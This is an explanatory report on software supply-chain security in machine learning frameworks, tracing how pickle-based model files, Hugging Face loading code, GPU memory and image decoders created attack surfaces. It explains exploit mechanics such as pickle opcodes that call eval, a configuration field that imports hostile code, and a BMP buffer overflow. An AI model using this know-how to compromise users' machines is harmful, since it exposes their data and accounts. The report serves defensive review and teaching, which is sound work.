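# Security review of machine learning frameworks: how new hardware, languages, compilers and file formats created new attack surfaces

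## The parts of a machine learning system and what a security review covers

A machine learning (ML) model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, together with a description of how to combine them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. To run the trained model, a computer needs a program to read the file of weights, other programs to do the arithmetic, and usually a specialised chip to do it quickly. Together these make up the ML stack. Much of it is new, and most users download nearly all of it from people they don't know.

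A security review of the machine learning stack is a deliberate search for flaws that an attacker could exploit. These flaws are usually in ordinary software or hardware, and the attacker usually wants to control the computer or see the data passing through it. The better-known adversarial attacks target the model itself, by fooling it with a doctored image or poisoning its training data. Smith and Ingram (2025) argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that attacks on the software and hardware are often more practical than adversarial ones, provided the attacker can get access to the system.

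*LeftoverLocals* (2024), from the New York security firm Trail of Bits, says that many parts of the machine learning stack carry unknown risks and "have not been rigorously reviewed by security experts". Testing whether that was true in January 2024, and how much of it is still true in late 2026, requires knowing who has examined which layers and what they found.

### The layers of the stack

A model file, such as the .pth checkpoint that users of the PyTorch framework exchange, holds the weights and sometimes the rest of the model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) sorts the common formats by whether the file alone is enough to rebuild the model and by whether it stores the model as code or as a declarative description. A .pth file counts as code because PyTorch writes it with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving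 objects, and a pickle file can call other Python code as it loads. A file that holds only weights is safer, but someone then has to supply the architecture code separately, and that code can also be hostile.

Early neural networks did not need code of their own because a configuration file could fully describe their standard layers, as Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*. Newer models often have custom components, such as a new attention mechanism (the part of a language model that relates words to one another), which their developers have to ship as Python code.

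The framework supplies the operations from which people build, train and run models. This report uses PyTorch as its running example. The Debian package of version 2.6.0, which includes PyTorch's *Security Policy*, contains about 1.28 million lines of Python and 900,000 of C++. Other libraries are built on top of frameworks. One of them, Hugging Face's Transformers, lets a user fetch and load a published model in one line of code, but it also brings in a lot of other people's code. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for Transformers, against 14 for requests, a Python package that a huge number of ordinary programs use.

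Below the framework, an ML compiler such as XLA turns the description of a model into optimised code for particular hardware. Other compilers work on one GPU kernel at a time. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU), and is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. The compiler clspv, for example, translates kernels written in the GPU language OpenCL into SPIR-V, an intermediate form that graphics drivers accept. The CLBlast library contains kernels for multiplying matrices, which makes up most of a neural network's computation. The driver, such as Mesa's for AMD hardware, passes the kernels to the chip. One such chip, the AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, has 84 compute units, each with 64 kilobytes of fast "local" memory.

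Serving software, such as the PyTorch project's TorchServe, takes users' requests over a network and passes them to a model. TorchServe also runs any Python code the model's author put in the model archive, and by default it lets an operator register a model from any web address, as PyTorch's documentation warns.

The boundaries between the layers of a machine learning system are partly a matter of convention. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on AI systems, uses three layers (application, software and hardware). *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, uses four parts, one of which is training data.

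### The vocabulary of security

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. For an ML system, that includes the model file, every package the system imports, every open network port, and any memory that two users of a GPU share.

A trust boundary is the point where data or instructions from an untrusted source reach a component that acts on them. Siddiq and colleagues describe three parties involved in a model hub, a public site where people download trained models. Users assume the site's defaults are safe, maintainers assume contributors publish responsibly, and contributors count on the site to verify and isolate what they upload. Each assumption might be reasonable on its own, but if all three parties make theirs, nobody checks the file.

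An organisation's supply chain is everything it gets from others to build or run its system, such as packages, models and chips. Serialization turns objects in a program's memory into a file, and deserialization rebuilds them. Loading a model is deserialization, and it becomes dangerous when the file can determine which functions the program calls. The usual worst case is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, with the victim's access to passwords, cloud accounts and data.

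A memory-safety flaw, a bug that lets a program read or write memory outside the area it was given, can also let an attacker run code. Python mostly prevents these flaws, but the fast parts of the stack are written in C++, which does not. The GitHub Advisory Database entry *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (January 2026) describes a crafted checkpoint that corrupts memory in PyTorch's "weights-only" loader, which exists so that people can open untrusted files. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

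A disclosed flaw normally receives a CVE identifier, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* defines as a unique label for one specific vulnerability, so that people can be sure they mean the same one. The number of CVEs is a poor measure of safety. Under PyTorch's policy, models are programs, and the dangers of running an untrusted one don't count as vulnerabilities in PyTorch, so the total leaves out a whole category of attack. A low count can also mean that nobody has looked. Keras, another popular framework, had no CVEs for its "safe mode" before Digregorio and colleagues read the code by hand and found three flaws.

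### What a review consists of

A review generally starts with a threat model, a written account of what data the system handles, where that data comes from, which parts trust which others, and who might attack. *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023) describes Trail of Bits' review of the object-detection system YOLOv7. The reviewers read the academic papers, code and user documentation to diagram the system's data flows. From the diagram they derived twelve threat scenarios, such as someone tampering with a dataset or taking over the host computer, and used them to decide which code to read most closely. In reading that code, with help from automated tools, they found five high-severity flaws.

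The review of safetensors, a model file format that stores only numbers and a short description of them, shows the later stages better. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes the review, which took two consultants one week in March 2023. The consultants started with a list of questions, including whether a hostile file could run code or crash the program, and whether the format's specification was precise enough that two programs would read the same file the same way. They ran nine automated tools that look for suspicious code patterns, out-of-date dependencies and untested code, then read the library by hand to check how it validated its input. They also wrote property tests, which generate many inputs and check that a rule always holds, in this case that saving an object and loading it again returns the same object.

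Fuzzing is similar to property testing. A tool feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs and checks for crashes. The safetensors library already had fuzzers, but the reviewers judged that it had too few tests of hostile input. They reported ten findings, none of high severity, and checked the fixes a month later before issuing the final report. The YOLOv7 review never got as far as checking fixes. Trail of Bits could not get a response from the maintainers, and the flaws were still unfixed when it published the review in November 2023.

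A security review cannot show that software is free of flaws. Dahlgren and colleagues say their review was time-limited and its findings should not be read as a complete list. It covered only one version of the code, so a feature added the following month would fall outside it. Reviewers also need a standard to check against. Trail of Bits knew of no common specification for how GPUs must handle sensitive data, and no portable set of tests for simple memory leaks. Without these, a reviewer can still find a leak in a GPU, but will struggle to establish that there isn't one.

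### Why a new component adds attack surface

A new file format needs a parser, which is the first code to process an untrusted file. Parsers can cause problems even when the format looks like plain data. YOLOv7 described its models in text files, and the function that read them passed parts of the text to Python's eval, which runs text as code. The safetensors header uses JSON, a text format whose standard doesn't specify how parsers must handle repeated keys. Some JSON parsers reject a file with a repeated key and others accept it, so two programs could in principle read the same file as two different models.

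New components also come with privileges. A Python package has all the access of the program that imports it and shares its memory. Gao and colleagues demonstrated this with a small dependency that changed PyTorch's value of pi to 3.0 for the entire program. A package added to draw progress bars could do the same.

A security review also covers assumptions about who can reach the component. PyTorch's tools for spreading work over several machines send messages unencrypted, accept connections from anywhere and execute the work they receive without any check. The developers did this for speed, assuming that only trusted machines share the network. PyTorch states that assumption in its security policy, which is better than usual, but an engineer who inherits a working cluster may never read it.

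The fourth problem is that few people know the new technology well. According to Trail of Bits, the manuals for a CPU's instruction set fill volumes, while NVIDIA's equivalent for its GPUs is a few short tables. GPUs were first built for graphics, where a leak seldom mattered, and their designs changed quickly. Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States add that conventional security assessments often miss the AI part of a system altogether.

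New components can also improve security. Safetensors, introduced in 2022, can hold only numbers, so it gives an attacker much less to exploit than pickle does. The gain is smaller when the old format stays in use, as it usually does for compatibility, because the attacker can then choose either one.

Flaws in separate layers can also combine. Banerjee and colleagues sketch an attack in which a malicious prompt triggers a bug in a software library, making the machine access the same rows of memory repeatedly. The resulting electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows that hold the model's weights, and the model then gives wrong answers. The attacker only needs to be able to send a prompt, whereas someone attacking the memory directly would already have to be running code on the machine.

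### One loading call, step by step

Suppose an engineer calls from_pretrained, the standard loading function in Transformers, with the name of a model on Hugging Face's hub and leaves the trust_remote_code option off, which is the default. Several parties influence what happens next, even though the call looks like opening a document.

1. The library looks up the name on the hub. Whoever controls that account controls the repository. It might be an attacker who copied a popular model and altered it, or one who stole the login of a respected author, in which case the download count and reputation look excellent.
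2. The files travel to her machine and into a local cache. Anyone who runs a mirror or proxy along the way, or who can write to the cache, can swap them. The original repository stays clean, and the altered copy loads again next time without any network traffic.
3. The library reads the configuration file, which the model's author wrote. It ought to contain settings such as the number of layers. A hostile author can put in any field at all, and the consequences depend on what the library does with it.
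4. The repository may include Python files. With trust_remote_code on, the library runs them with the engineer's full privileges. With the option off, it should ignore them. One path in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 copied an author's file to disk before asking for consent, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026). The file did not run, but it stayed in the cache even if the user refused.
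5. The library loads the weights, again from the author. An unrestricted pickle file can run code at this point. A safetensors file cannot do so by design, though a hostile author could still supply weights that make the model misbehave, or a malformed file aimed at a bug in the parser.
6. Throughout, the work passes through packages from hundreds of other maintainers. Any one of them who turned hostile, or lost control of an account, could read or change everything in the program's memory.
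7. The framework sends the weights to the GPU and launches kernels. The authors of the kernels and driver, and the chip's maker, control what runs there. Another user of the same GPU may be able to watch: on some AMD hardware, Trail of Bits reconstructed a chatbot's replies from data that earlier kernels had left in local memory.

For about six months, step 3 alone was enough to let an attacker take over the machine. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes the flaw, CVE-2026-4372. Transformers copied every field of the configuration file onto an internal object, including fields that only the library itself should set. One such field selected the attention code. Since March 2025 the library had also been able to fetch compiled attention kernels from the hub, so if the field held the name of a repository, the library downloaded a Python package from there and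 imported it, which ran the package's code. The developers had guarded the public version of the field but overlooked the internal one. The attack did not depend on the option trust_remote_code, so leaving it off gave no protection.

Each weakness was fairly harmless on its own. Before March 2025, a reviewer of the configuration code could reasonably have dismissed the indiscriminate copying of fields as untidy, because no field could yet trigger anything dangerous.

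The flaw affected Transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines that also had an optional package named kernels. Pluto Security counted roughly 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions before the fix in March 2026, but only about 1.7 million of the kernels package. The smaller number is the better guide to exposure, though it includes many repeat downloads by automated systems. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly Transformers installs.

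## How pickle became the default way to save models, 1990s to 2020

In the loading call above, an unrestricted pickle file could run code when the library read the weights. The design that allows this is older than every framework in use today. Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, introduced pickle in April 1995 in *Python 1.2 released*, which describes it in one line as a way of putting objects into persistent storage. By 2002 Python programmers were openly discussing how to attack it, and in 2003 Python's developers stopped trying to make it safe. Machine learning libraries adopted it anyway, and by 2020 people were using it to exchange models with strangers.

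### The pickle machine

A pickle file is a program. The comments in Python's *"Executable documentation" for the pickle module* describe it as a sequence of instructions, or opcodes, for a small virtual machine (a processor that exists only in software). The machine executes each opcode once, in order, until it reaches the STOP opcode. It has no loops, conditional branches or arithmetic.

The unpickler keeps objects in a stack and a memo. Most opcodes either put an object on top of the stack or take objects off it. The memo is a numbered list of objects that the program may need again. Without it, a list that held the same object twice would load with two separate copies, and Python could never finish saving a list that contained itself.

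Most opcodes build ordinary data. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* traces what happens when Python loads the pickle of `[1, '2', {3: 4}]`, a list containing a number, a piece of text and a dictionary that maps 3 to 4. It takes fifteen opcodes:

| Step | Opcode | Effect | Stack afterwards (top at the right) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | PROTO | Gives the version of the format | empty |
| 2 | FRAME | Gives the size of the block that follows, so Python can read ahead | empty |
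| 3 | EMPTY_LIST | Adds an empty list | `[]` |
| 4 | MEMOIZE | Records the list in memo slot 0 | `[]` |
| 5 | MARK | Adds a marker where a group of items begins | `[]`, mark |
| 6 | BININT1 | Adds the number 1 | `[]`, mark, `1` |
| 7 | SHORT_BINUNICODE | Adds the text '2' | `[]`, mark, `1`, `'2'` |
| 8 | MEMOIZE | Records the text in slot 1 | `[]`, mark, `1`, `'2'` |
| 9 | EMPTY_DICT | Adds an empty dictionary | `[]`, mark, `1`, `'2'`, `{}` |
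| 10 | MEMOIZE | Records the dictionary in slot 2 | `[]`, mark, `1`, `'2'`, `{}` |
| 11 | BININT1 | Adds the number 3 | `[]`, mark, `1`, `'2'`, `{}`, `3` |
| 12 | BININT1 | Adds the number 4 | `[]`, mark, `1`, `'2'`, `{}`, `3`, `4` |
| 13 | SETITEM | Takes off 3 and 4 and enters them in the dictionary | `[]`, mark, `1`, `'2'`, `{3: 4}` |
| 14 | APPENDS | Moves everything above the marker into the list | `[1, '2', {3: 4}]` |
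| 15 | STOP | Returns the object on top of the stack | empty |

Python fills in the memo in case one of the objects turns up again later, but nothing in this file reads it back. The fifteen opcodes can only assemble data, and if pickle had only opcodes like these, it would be roughly as safe as JSON.

Two other opcodes make pickle dangerous. GLOBAL is followed by the names of a Python module and of a function or class inside it. The machine imports the module if the program hasn't already done so, and puts the function or class on the stack. Newer pickles mostly use a variant, STACK_GLOBAL, which takes the two names from the stack. REDUCE takes a function and a tuple of arguments off the stack, calls the function with those arguments, and puts the result back.

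Trail of Bits demonstrated this by adding one call to the list above. The altered file uses GLOBAL to fetch eval, the Python function that runs text as code, then uses REDUCE to call it with the text `print("Hello World!")`. Loading the file prints the greeting. The remaining opcodes then build the list as before, so the loading program still receives `[1, '2', {3: 4}]`. The greeting is the only sign that anything else happened, and an attacker would leave it out.

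GLOBAL can fetch a function that runs system commands as easily as it fetches eval. It can do harm even without REDUCE, because importing a Python module runs its top-level code. A pickle can call functions defined elsewhere but cannot define its own, and only in that second sense are the comments in Python's documentation right to list "no function calls" among the machine's limitations. The lack of loops and branches offers no protection, because the functions a pickle calls can contain them.

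### Why legitimate objects need a function call

Pickle's designers included these opcodes deliberately. By default, pickle saves an object as the name of its class and a dictionary of its attributes. To load it, Python creates an empty instance of the class and fills in the attributes, usually without running the class's constructor. This is enough for a simple class written in Python.

Saving an object's Python attributes doesn't work for every object. A type written in C, such as an array of numbers, may keep its contents in a block of memory that isn't among those attributes. An open file can't be saved for use on another machine, or even on the same machine the next day. Python's *pickle* manual page gives the example of an object that reads a text file line by line. Its class saves the file's name and the current line number, so restoring the object requires running code that reopens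 the file and reads forward to that line.

The most general way to supply such code is a method named `__reduce__`. van Rossum and Peters (2003), in *PEP 307*, one of the Python Enhancement Proposals through which the language's developers agree on changes, give its full definition. Apart from a special case for objects that can be found by name, the method returns a tuple of two to five items. The first is a function f and the second is a tuple of arguments (a₁, …, aₙ). On loading, Python computes

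obj = f(a₁, …, aₙ)

and this is often all there is to it. The optional items let Python finish the object: a state to apply to it, a series of elements to append if it behaves like a list, and a series of keys and values to set if it behaves like a dictionary. Python 3.8 later added a sixth item, a function that controls how the state is applied.

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) sketches how a machine learning library pickles a tensor, which is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. The tensor's `__reduce__` method returns a function for reading weights and the name of the file that holds them. Python writes both into the pickle. When someone loads the model, Python calls the function and gets the tensor back.

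Python calls `__reduce__` when it saves an object, and writes only the return value to the file. On loading, Python reads a function's name and some arguments, with no evidence that any class produced them, so an attacker can write the same bytes by hand. The unpickler handles a function that rebuilds a tensor and a function that deletes a directory in the same way. To treat them differently, it would need an outside list of acceptable functions.

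### A warning in place of a check

Pickle did not save code objects, the compiled bodies of Python functions. Early versions of the manual presented this as a safety benefit, and the *pickle* page for Python 1.4 noted that it "avoids the possibility of smuggling Trojan horses into a program". The argument overlooked that a pickle doesn't need to carry code if it can name functions already on the victim's machine. The same page explains that pickle stores classes by name and re-imports them on loading.

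The sentence was still in the manual for Python 1.5.2. Epler (2002) wrote in *Exploit for a security hole in the pickle module*, a message to the Python mailing list, that people had nonetheless "always generally considered" that a carefully made pickle could run arbitrary code. Epler described two holes. The older unpickler decoded stored text by passing it to eval, so a malformed string could contain a command. Python 2.0 closed that hole. The other was more fundamental. Pickle rebuilt some objects by calling a class with arguments, and since Python calls functions the same way, a file could name a function instead.

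Python 2.2 added a check for this. Before calling a function, the unpickler looked for it in a register of safe functions, or for an attribute on it named `__safe_for_unpickling__`. Section 3.14.6 of the Python 2.2 manual, *Security*, explains the check but still advises against unpickling data from dubious sources, such as a network connection. A footnote adds that Python's own Cookie module tried by default to unpickle whatever a web browser sent it as a cookie, and calls this "a huge security hole". Since Python's standard library contained this mistake, it is not very surprising that other people's libraries did too.

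The check lasted for one version. In January 2003 a developer of a web toolkit asked whether it was safe to unpickle data from the network if the program permitted only certain classes. Van Rossum (2003) replied in *new features for 2.3?* that he "didn't write pickling with safety in mind". Jim Fulton had thought about safety when writing cPickle, the faster version in C, but van Rossum didn't think anyone had seriously looked for holes. He said there might be accidental holes, where the code failed to check for bad data, and conceptual ones that nobody could fix without a complete redesign.

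Later that month *PEP 307* made the decision official. Van Rossum and Peters argued that the checks gave "a false sense of security", because bugs in Python 2.2 made them easy to get around and nobody had done the extensive audit needed to show that a hostile pickle could not call unwanted code. They thought it better to know that a format was insecure than to trust one that nobody had examined properly. Python 2.3 removed the checks, and its manual instead warned people not to unpickle data from an untrusted or unauthenticated source.

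Pickle's own developers said that nobody had reviewed this layer of the machine learning stack and that they had decided not to. Comments in Python's source explain that "there isn't a use case that warrants the expense of such an analysis". That was sensible in 2003, when people mostly used pickle to store their own data, and auditors might well have concluded that the old check was beyond repair. But the judgement depended on how people used the format, and nothing obliged anyone to revisit it when that use changed.

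The only protection left to programmers after the removal was to write their own unpickler, overriding the method that looks up names (now called find_class) so that it refuses any name not on a list. The current manual has an example that permits five harmless built-in types and blocks everything else. Such an unpickler is called a restricted loader, and its safety depends entirely on what is on the list.

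### The demonstrations of 2011

The manual's warning does not seem to have reached everyone who needed it. *Exploiting misuse of Python's "pickle"* (2011), a post on Nelson Elhage's blog Made of Bugs, describes a network server that expected each client to send an authentication token. The token was a pickle containing some data and a signature that proved the data was genuine. The server had to unpickle the token before it could check the signature, so a hostile client's code would run before the check. Encrypting the connection did not help, because the attacker was the client. The attack was not new, but when Elhage asked some friends, few of them knew how easy it was. The practice of unpickling whatever arrives over a network reappeared in the 2020s, when developers copied it from one model-serving program to another.

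Marco Slaviero of the security firm SensePost went further at the Black Hat conference that August. His project began with an examination of memcached servers, which hold temporary copies of data for websites. Some owners had left these servers open to anyone on the internet. *Playing with Python Pickle #1* reports that pickled Python was the most common data format in those caches, apart from fragments of web pages. An outsider who could write to such a cache could replace a stored page with a program.

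Slaviero (2011), in *Sour Pickles*, found that existing attacks were toy examples, and built a set of reliable ones along with tools for inserting them into a legitimate pickle. The original object would still load normally if the inserted instructions left the stack as it was before they ran. Slaviero also searched public Python code for vulnerable programs and found a number of them. One was PyTables, a library for large scientific datasets, which in certain circumstances tried to unpickle the title of a new table. Its documentation did not mention the risk. Slaviero looked for obvious flaws and did not read any program's full source, so the search shows that the problem existed in real software but not how common it was.

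Slaviero was sceptical of restricted loaders. An allowlist of just four of Python's built-in functions let an attacker load any class, because some of those functions could fetch others. Slaviero advised readers to "Either trust completely or discard". That is probably too strong as a general rule, since a short list of inert types like the one in Python's manual gives an attacker much less to work with. But it was good advice for anyone tempted to add functions to the list one at a time until their files loaded.

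The Python documents show that the dangers of pickle were publicized from about 2001, although Kellas and colleagues write that they "have been publicized since 2011". The new developments in 2011 were working tools and an audience of security professionals. Warnings to programmers also continued. Gaynor's talk at the 2014 PyCon conference, *Pickles are for Delis, not Software*, covered the format's serious consequences for security and maintainability. By then researchers were already saving trained models with pickle.

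### From scientific Python into machine learning

Pickle entered the field through the numerical libraries that machine learning in Python depends on. NumPy, the standard library for arrays, has had its own file format, .npy, since about 2008. It stores an ordinary array of numbers as a short header and the raw bytes, without pickle. But NumPy pickles object arrays, because their elements can be any Python objects and so have no fixed layout in bytes. Both kinds of array are saved with the same file extension, and for years the same function loaded either one without requiring the user to allow pickle.

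That changed in April 2019. According to the release notes for NumPy 1.16.3, the developers switched the default of the allow_pickle option from on to off, so users now have to set it to load an object array. The developers knew the change would break existing programs and made it in response to a vulnerability report, CVE-2019-6446. Launchpad's *CVE 2019-6446* marks the report "DISPUTED" because third parties objected that loading pickled arrays from a trusted source was legitimate.

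Both sides had a point. NumPy was doing what its developers intended, and Python's manual had described the danger for sixteen years, but a user opening somebody else's .npy file could reasonably have expected an array of numbers. Turning the option off by default preserved the legitimate use, which now required one extra argument. The identifier was less helpful than the fix because it listed only versions up to 1.16.0 as affected, and someone who upgraded to 1.16.2 was outside that range but still had the old default.

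Scikit-learn, a library of classical machine learning methods first released in 2010, had more reason to use pickle because its models are Python objects of many different classes. A trained decision tree has a very different structure from a trained linear regression, and a pipeline can chain several models together with the steps that prepare their data. Pickle can save any of these in one call. For the many models that contain large NumPy arrays, the scikit-learn documentation recommended joblib, a companion library that stores such arrays more efficiently. Joblib uses pickle underneath, so a hostile joblib file can do anything a hostile pickle can.

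PyTorch followed in early 2017. Its torch.save function accepts nearly any Python object. It writes the numbers inside tensors as raw bytes and pickles everything else. In the pickle, each tensor appears as a call to a PyTorch function that rebuilds it from arguments such as its shape and the label of its block of bytes. This is the intended use of `__reduce__`, and it fills even harmless PyTorch files with GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes, so nobody can spot a malicious model just by looking for them.

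PyTorch users had two ways to save a model. They could pickle the whole model object, which was convenient but fragile. Pickle stores only the name of a class, so the file stopped loading if somebody renamed or moved the class. Or they could save a state_dict, a dictionary of named weights, and rebuild the model from its source code before loading the weights. Sharing a state_dict became the usual practice. torch.save still used pickle for this, although a state_dict contains just names and numbers and needs hardly any of pickle's flexibility.

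In late 2018 Hugging Face published a PyTorch version of BERT, a language model that Google had released for its own framework, TensorFlow. TensorFlow's checkpoint files hold arrays of numbers and cannot call Python functions. Hugging Face converted the weights into a pickled state_dict, which can run code when it is loaded. It named the file pytorch_model.bin, so the extension did not show that the file was a pickle. That filename became the convention for other models in the company's library, and around the end of 2019 Hugging Face began letting users upload their own models.

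PyTorch Hub, which opened in 2019, was an index of GitHub repositories. Its loading function downloaded a repository and ran Python code from it, so pickle added little to the danger, since a hostile author could put the attack in the code. When the firm Trail of Bits raised the matter in 2021, the maintainers said they checked submissions for quality and usefulness but did not audit the code for security.

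None of the machine learning libraries that Trail of Bits inspected that year had a restricted loader, although the hook that van Rossum had kept in 2003 was available to all of them.

### Frameworks that used other encodings

Developers had alternatives to pickle. Protocol Buffers, an encoding from Google, requires a schema that lists the fields a message may contain and the type of each. A program that reads the message fills in those fields. The encoding has no opcode for calling a function, and a file cannot add one.

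TensorFlow used Protocol Buffers for the structure of its SavedModel format and kept the weights in separate files. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format for moving models between frameworks, also uses Protocol Buffers. An ONNX file describes a model as a graph of standard operations, such as multiplying two matrices, and the numbers they work on. The program that loads the file supplies its own code for each operation.

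Researchers find it harder to save a new kind of layer in ONNX than in pickle. Pickle can save the layer right away, as long as the person loading the file has the same source code. To use ONNX, the layer's inventor has to express it in terms of existing operations, or write an extension and persuade other people to install it. This was a bigger problem in machine learning than in most fields because new architectures appeared every few weeks.

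A format without function calls can still be harmful. Kellas and colleagues note that both SavedModel and ONNX permit operations that an attacker could abuse in some settings, though they knew of no real attacks. They put HDF5, a scientific data format that the Keras framework used for its models, in a riskier category with pickle because its files can carry executable content.

Practical reasons are probably enough to explain the choice of Protocol Buffers, even if security played no part. Pickle works only in Python, a limitation documented in its manual since the 1990s. Google needed to run TensorFlow models in C++ servers and on phones, and a format for exchanging models between frameworks could hardly depend on one language's internal objects. PyTorch was first built for researchers who worked entirely in Python, so the limitation hardly affected them.

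### Why pickle spread

Trail of Bits attributes pickle's popularity to its convenience. It comes with Python, so it needs no extra package, and it supports custom objects. It also makes models portable and lets people pause training and resume it later. These are all real advantages, but some matter more than others.

The weakest explanation for pickle's adoption is that it needed no extra dependency. Anyone saving a neural network in Python almost certainly had NumPy installed already and could have stored the weights in .npy files without pickle. Convenience did matter in a narrower sense, because torch.save took one line and required no decisions.

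Support for custom objects explains much more, especially for scikit-learn. Its developers would otherwise have had to design a file layout for every kind of model and keep each one up to date. This reason is weaker for PyTorch's shared weights, because a state_dict contains little besides numbers. Trail of Bits suggested in 2021 that a format like JSON would be enough for a state_dict. JSON would have been a poor choice for large models, since a 32-bit number takes four bytes in binary and often ten or more as text. But a short header followed by raw bytes, which NumPy had been using for a decade, would have worked.

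The need to resume interrupted training is probably the best explanation for why PyTorch pickled everything. Training a large network can take days or weeks, and machines fail. To continue from where it stopped, a program needs the weights, the internal state of the algorithm that adjusts them, the position in the training schedule, and often the state of the random number generator. It may also need settings the researcher has added. Pickle can store all of this as one dictionary in one file. The person who loads the checkpoint is normally the person who saved it, so the warning in Python's manual doesn't apply. But once training is finished, the researcher deletes the parts nobody else needs and publishes the rest, and strangers who load the file have to trust it.

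The influence of research culture is harder to document. Machine learning researchers had long exchanged code with colleagues and with authors whose papers they had read, and loading another group's pickle adds little risk for someone who already plans to run that group's code. Pretrained models also gave people a reason to share files more widely, and even companies that would never have released their source code could release weights. Trail of Bits observed that developers tended to regard pretrained models as free by-products, which they could publish while keeping the training data and algorithms private.

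Ignorance also played some role, though not among pickle's maintainers, who had published warnings about it since before any of these libraries existed. The warning was easy to miss because it appeared on pickle's manual page, while people loaded models using torch.load, joblib.load, or a Hugging Face function that called torch.load. These functions made pickle easier to use, but they also made it harder for people to notice they were using it.

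Pickle had been tolerable while people loaded files from sources they knew, but the hubs let a single loading call fetch a stranger's file and unpickle it, the kind of use Python's developers had ruled out in 2003. No single party had decided to allow this. PyTorch had provided a general tool for saving objects, researchers had used it for weights, and the hubs distributed the resulting files. By 2020, any replacement would also have had to deal with the files and loading code already in circulation. Kellas and colleagues found in March 2025 that about 45% of popular repositories on Hugging Face still contained a pickled model.

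## The first security studies of ML frameworks, 2017 to 2022

A framework that avoids pickle still has to process untrusted data. An image classifier must decode a picture before classifying it, and in 2017 it usually did so with C or C++ code in which a malformed file could corrupt memory. Two research groups published the results of searches for such flaws that year. Over the next five years, people reported hundreds more in TensorFlow, and its developers documented which problems they would fix and which they would leave users to handle.

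### Two searches for ordinary bugs

In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) examined OpenCV, a computer vision library, and Malheur, a tool that sorts malware into families. They used American Fuzzy Lop, a fuzzer that looks for crashes by repeatedly mutating a file. They also wanted to find bugs that produced wrong answers. Such bugs don't normally cause crashes, so they altered the programs, a method they called "steered fuzzing". One change hid ordinary parsing crashes from the fuzzer. Another made OpenCV's face-detection program crash whenever it failed to find a face. Starting from a portrait, the fuzzer produced, after 10.1 million mutations, an image that Google Photos displayed properly but OpenCV decoded wrongly, so the program no longer found the face.

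They found seven bugs and could exploit six of them. Three were in OpenCV, two in Malheur and one in libarchive, which Malheur used to unpack files. They found the seventh, in scikit-learn, by reading the code, because the fuzzer did not work with Python. The libarchive bug let an attacker run arbitrary code, and both Linux and Apple's OS X shipped with the library. One of the Malheur bugs let a corrupted archive overwrite the program's table of features, including the rows for samples that other people had submitted. They demonstrated this attack with a standard memory defence turned off, so a real attacker would probably have needed a second flaw.

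Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, studied three deep learning frameworks. They measured how much code each contained and how many other packages it relied on:

| Framework | Lines of code | Dependencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TensorFlow 1.2.1 | over 887,000 | 97 Python modules |
| Caffe 1.0 | over 127,000 | 137 software libraries |
| Torch7, with OpenCV added | over 590,000 | 48 Lua modules |

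They found dozens of flaws, mainly by fuzzing, and 15 of these received CVE identifiers. All 15 were in dependencies: eleven in OpenCV and one each in NumPy, Python's wave module, and the image libraries Jasper and OpenEXR. The NumPy flaw was an endless loop that a crafted sound file could trigger, hanging a program that classified city noises.

The most serious flaw was in OpenCV's code for BMP images. A BMP file can include a table of colours, and its header gives the number of entries. OpenCV set aside a buffer for 256 colours but copied as many as the header specified, so a larger number made it write past the end of the buffer. Xiao and colleagues used a crafted image to take remote control of a machine running one of Caffe's sample classifiers.

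The study showed that a framework's users are exposed to flaws in its image decoders. It showed much less about the frameworks' own code. Xiao and colleagues explained one reason that code is hard to fuzz. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the inputs that make a program take a new path. Every image goes through the same layers of arithmetic in a neural network, so nearly all images take the same path, and coverage gives the fuzzer almost no guidance after the image has been decoded.

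### The competition from adversarial examples

Most researchers interested in attacks on machine learning were then working on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had found that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network classify it differently. These attacks work even if the software has no bugs, because the weakness is in what the network has learned.

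Stevens and colleagues argued that exploiting bugs was strictly more powerful than using adversarial examples. Their altered portrait worked at the first attempt regardless of the learned model, and the Malheur attack could change results for other people's data. They were right about the programs they had broken, but a patch to OpenCV's decoder stops the altered portrait from working against any model that uses the library, while an adversarial example still works when all the software is up to date.

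Three bugs that allowed code execution or a crash received CVE identifiers. Those that only produced wrong predictions or groupings did not, and developers marked many of them "WONTFIX". In 2019, the survey *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* found that most research still concerned leaks of private data and the correctness of classifications, and called for more auditing of implementations.

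In December 2017 the Chinese company Tencent announced that its Blade security team had found flaws while reviewing TensorFlow's code. Caixin's *Tencent Finds Vulnerabilities in Google's AI System* (2017) quotes an unnamed person at Google's Beijing office, who said that TensorFlow was an open-source platform and that users could be vulnerable to third-party software they had not tested.

### "Models are programs"

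TensorFlow's developers gave a fuller version of that answer in their security policy. In the November 2019 version, they wrote that models "are programs, and need to be treated as such from a security perspective". A model could read and write files, use the network and start other processes, all with the permissions of the TensorFlow process, and TensorFlow would not contain it.

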